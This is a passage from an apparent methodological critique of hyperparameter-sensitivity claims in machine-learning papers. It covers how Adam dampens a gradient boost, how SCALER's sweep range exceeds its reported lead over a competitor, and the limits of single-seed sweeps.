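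Vo and colleagues found a likely reason in their choice of optimiser. The boost multiplies the gradients used to update the model, but on this test they trained with Adam, which rescales gradients by their recent size and so cancels much of any multiplication. In one measurement, a 48% boost increased the actual updates by only 17%. With plain gradient descent, the updates were much closer to the intended size, and the boost, combined with another balancing method, raised accuracy by 1.7 points (p = 0.032). The same comparison under Adam showed a change of −0.1 points.

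The plain version was untuned and far less accurate overall (56% against 73%), so it isn't a better way to train the model, but it does act as a check on the flat curve. The strength of the boost seems not to matter on this test mainly because another component compensates, so an operator who changes the optimiser can't rely on the result. Vo and colleagues think the curve may also be flat because the weaker inputs in these datasets contain little useful information to recover.

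**A sweep reported as flat varied by more than the method's lead.** Xu and colleagues have a section headed "SCALER is not sensitive to hyperparameters". Their method drops a type of puzzle after the model has failed every attempt, or has stayed at the highest difficulty, for a set number of steps in a row. They set both step limits to the same value and tried 1, 5 and 10. Average accuracy over five benchmarks was 38.89%, 40.18% and 38.12%, a range of 2.06 points. Changing the number of steps used to judge whether progress has stalled gave a range of 0.63 points.

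On the same model, SCALER beat the best competing method by 1.11 points (40.18% against 39.07%), but it would have scored below that competitor at either of the other two limits. If a range of 2 points is just noise, the lead could easily be noise too, and if it is a real effect, the method is sensitive to the setting. The sweep can't show which is true without repeated runs or a margin, but either way, Xu and colleagues can't claim both a clear lead and insensitivity.

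They also say the other limits do worse because a low limit discards puzzles too soon and a high one wastes training on unsuitable puzzles. That may be right, but it depends on the differences being real. The default has the highest average in both sweeps, but they chose it partly from these results, so some of its lead may be luck from picking the best value.

Meng and colleagues trained 17 configurations, all with seed 42, and took the baseline's scores from an earlier paper instead of retraining it. Eleven of the runs each changed one of five settings. A sweep with one seed gives no estimate of the variation between seeds, so it can reveal a large failure but can't rule out a small effect.

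Some of their settings also have little opportunity to affect performance. The method rescores the hints about seven times in 2,960 training steps, and retires a hint that it has passed over three times in a row. One setting is the base interval between rescorings, with values of 100, 200 and 400 steps. By the paper's formula, an interval of 400 leaves only three rescorings, so no hint can retire before the last one, and the rule that revives retired hints after every fifth rescoring never applies. The scores also come from a frozen copy of the original model, so rescoring can't reflect what the model has learned. If performance didn't change with the interval, that would be weak evidence about a version that scored hints with the current model.

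The design includes two pairs of runs with the same settings, which may allow some of the noise to be estimated without further training. The main run matches the "Full" run in the ablation study, and the ablation without smoothing matches the sweep's run with a smoothing value of 1.0. If Meng and colleagues trained the runs in each pair separately, the difference between their scores shows how much the score changes when only the seed changes. Any effect in the sweep no larger than those differences could be chance.
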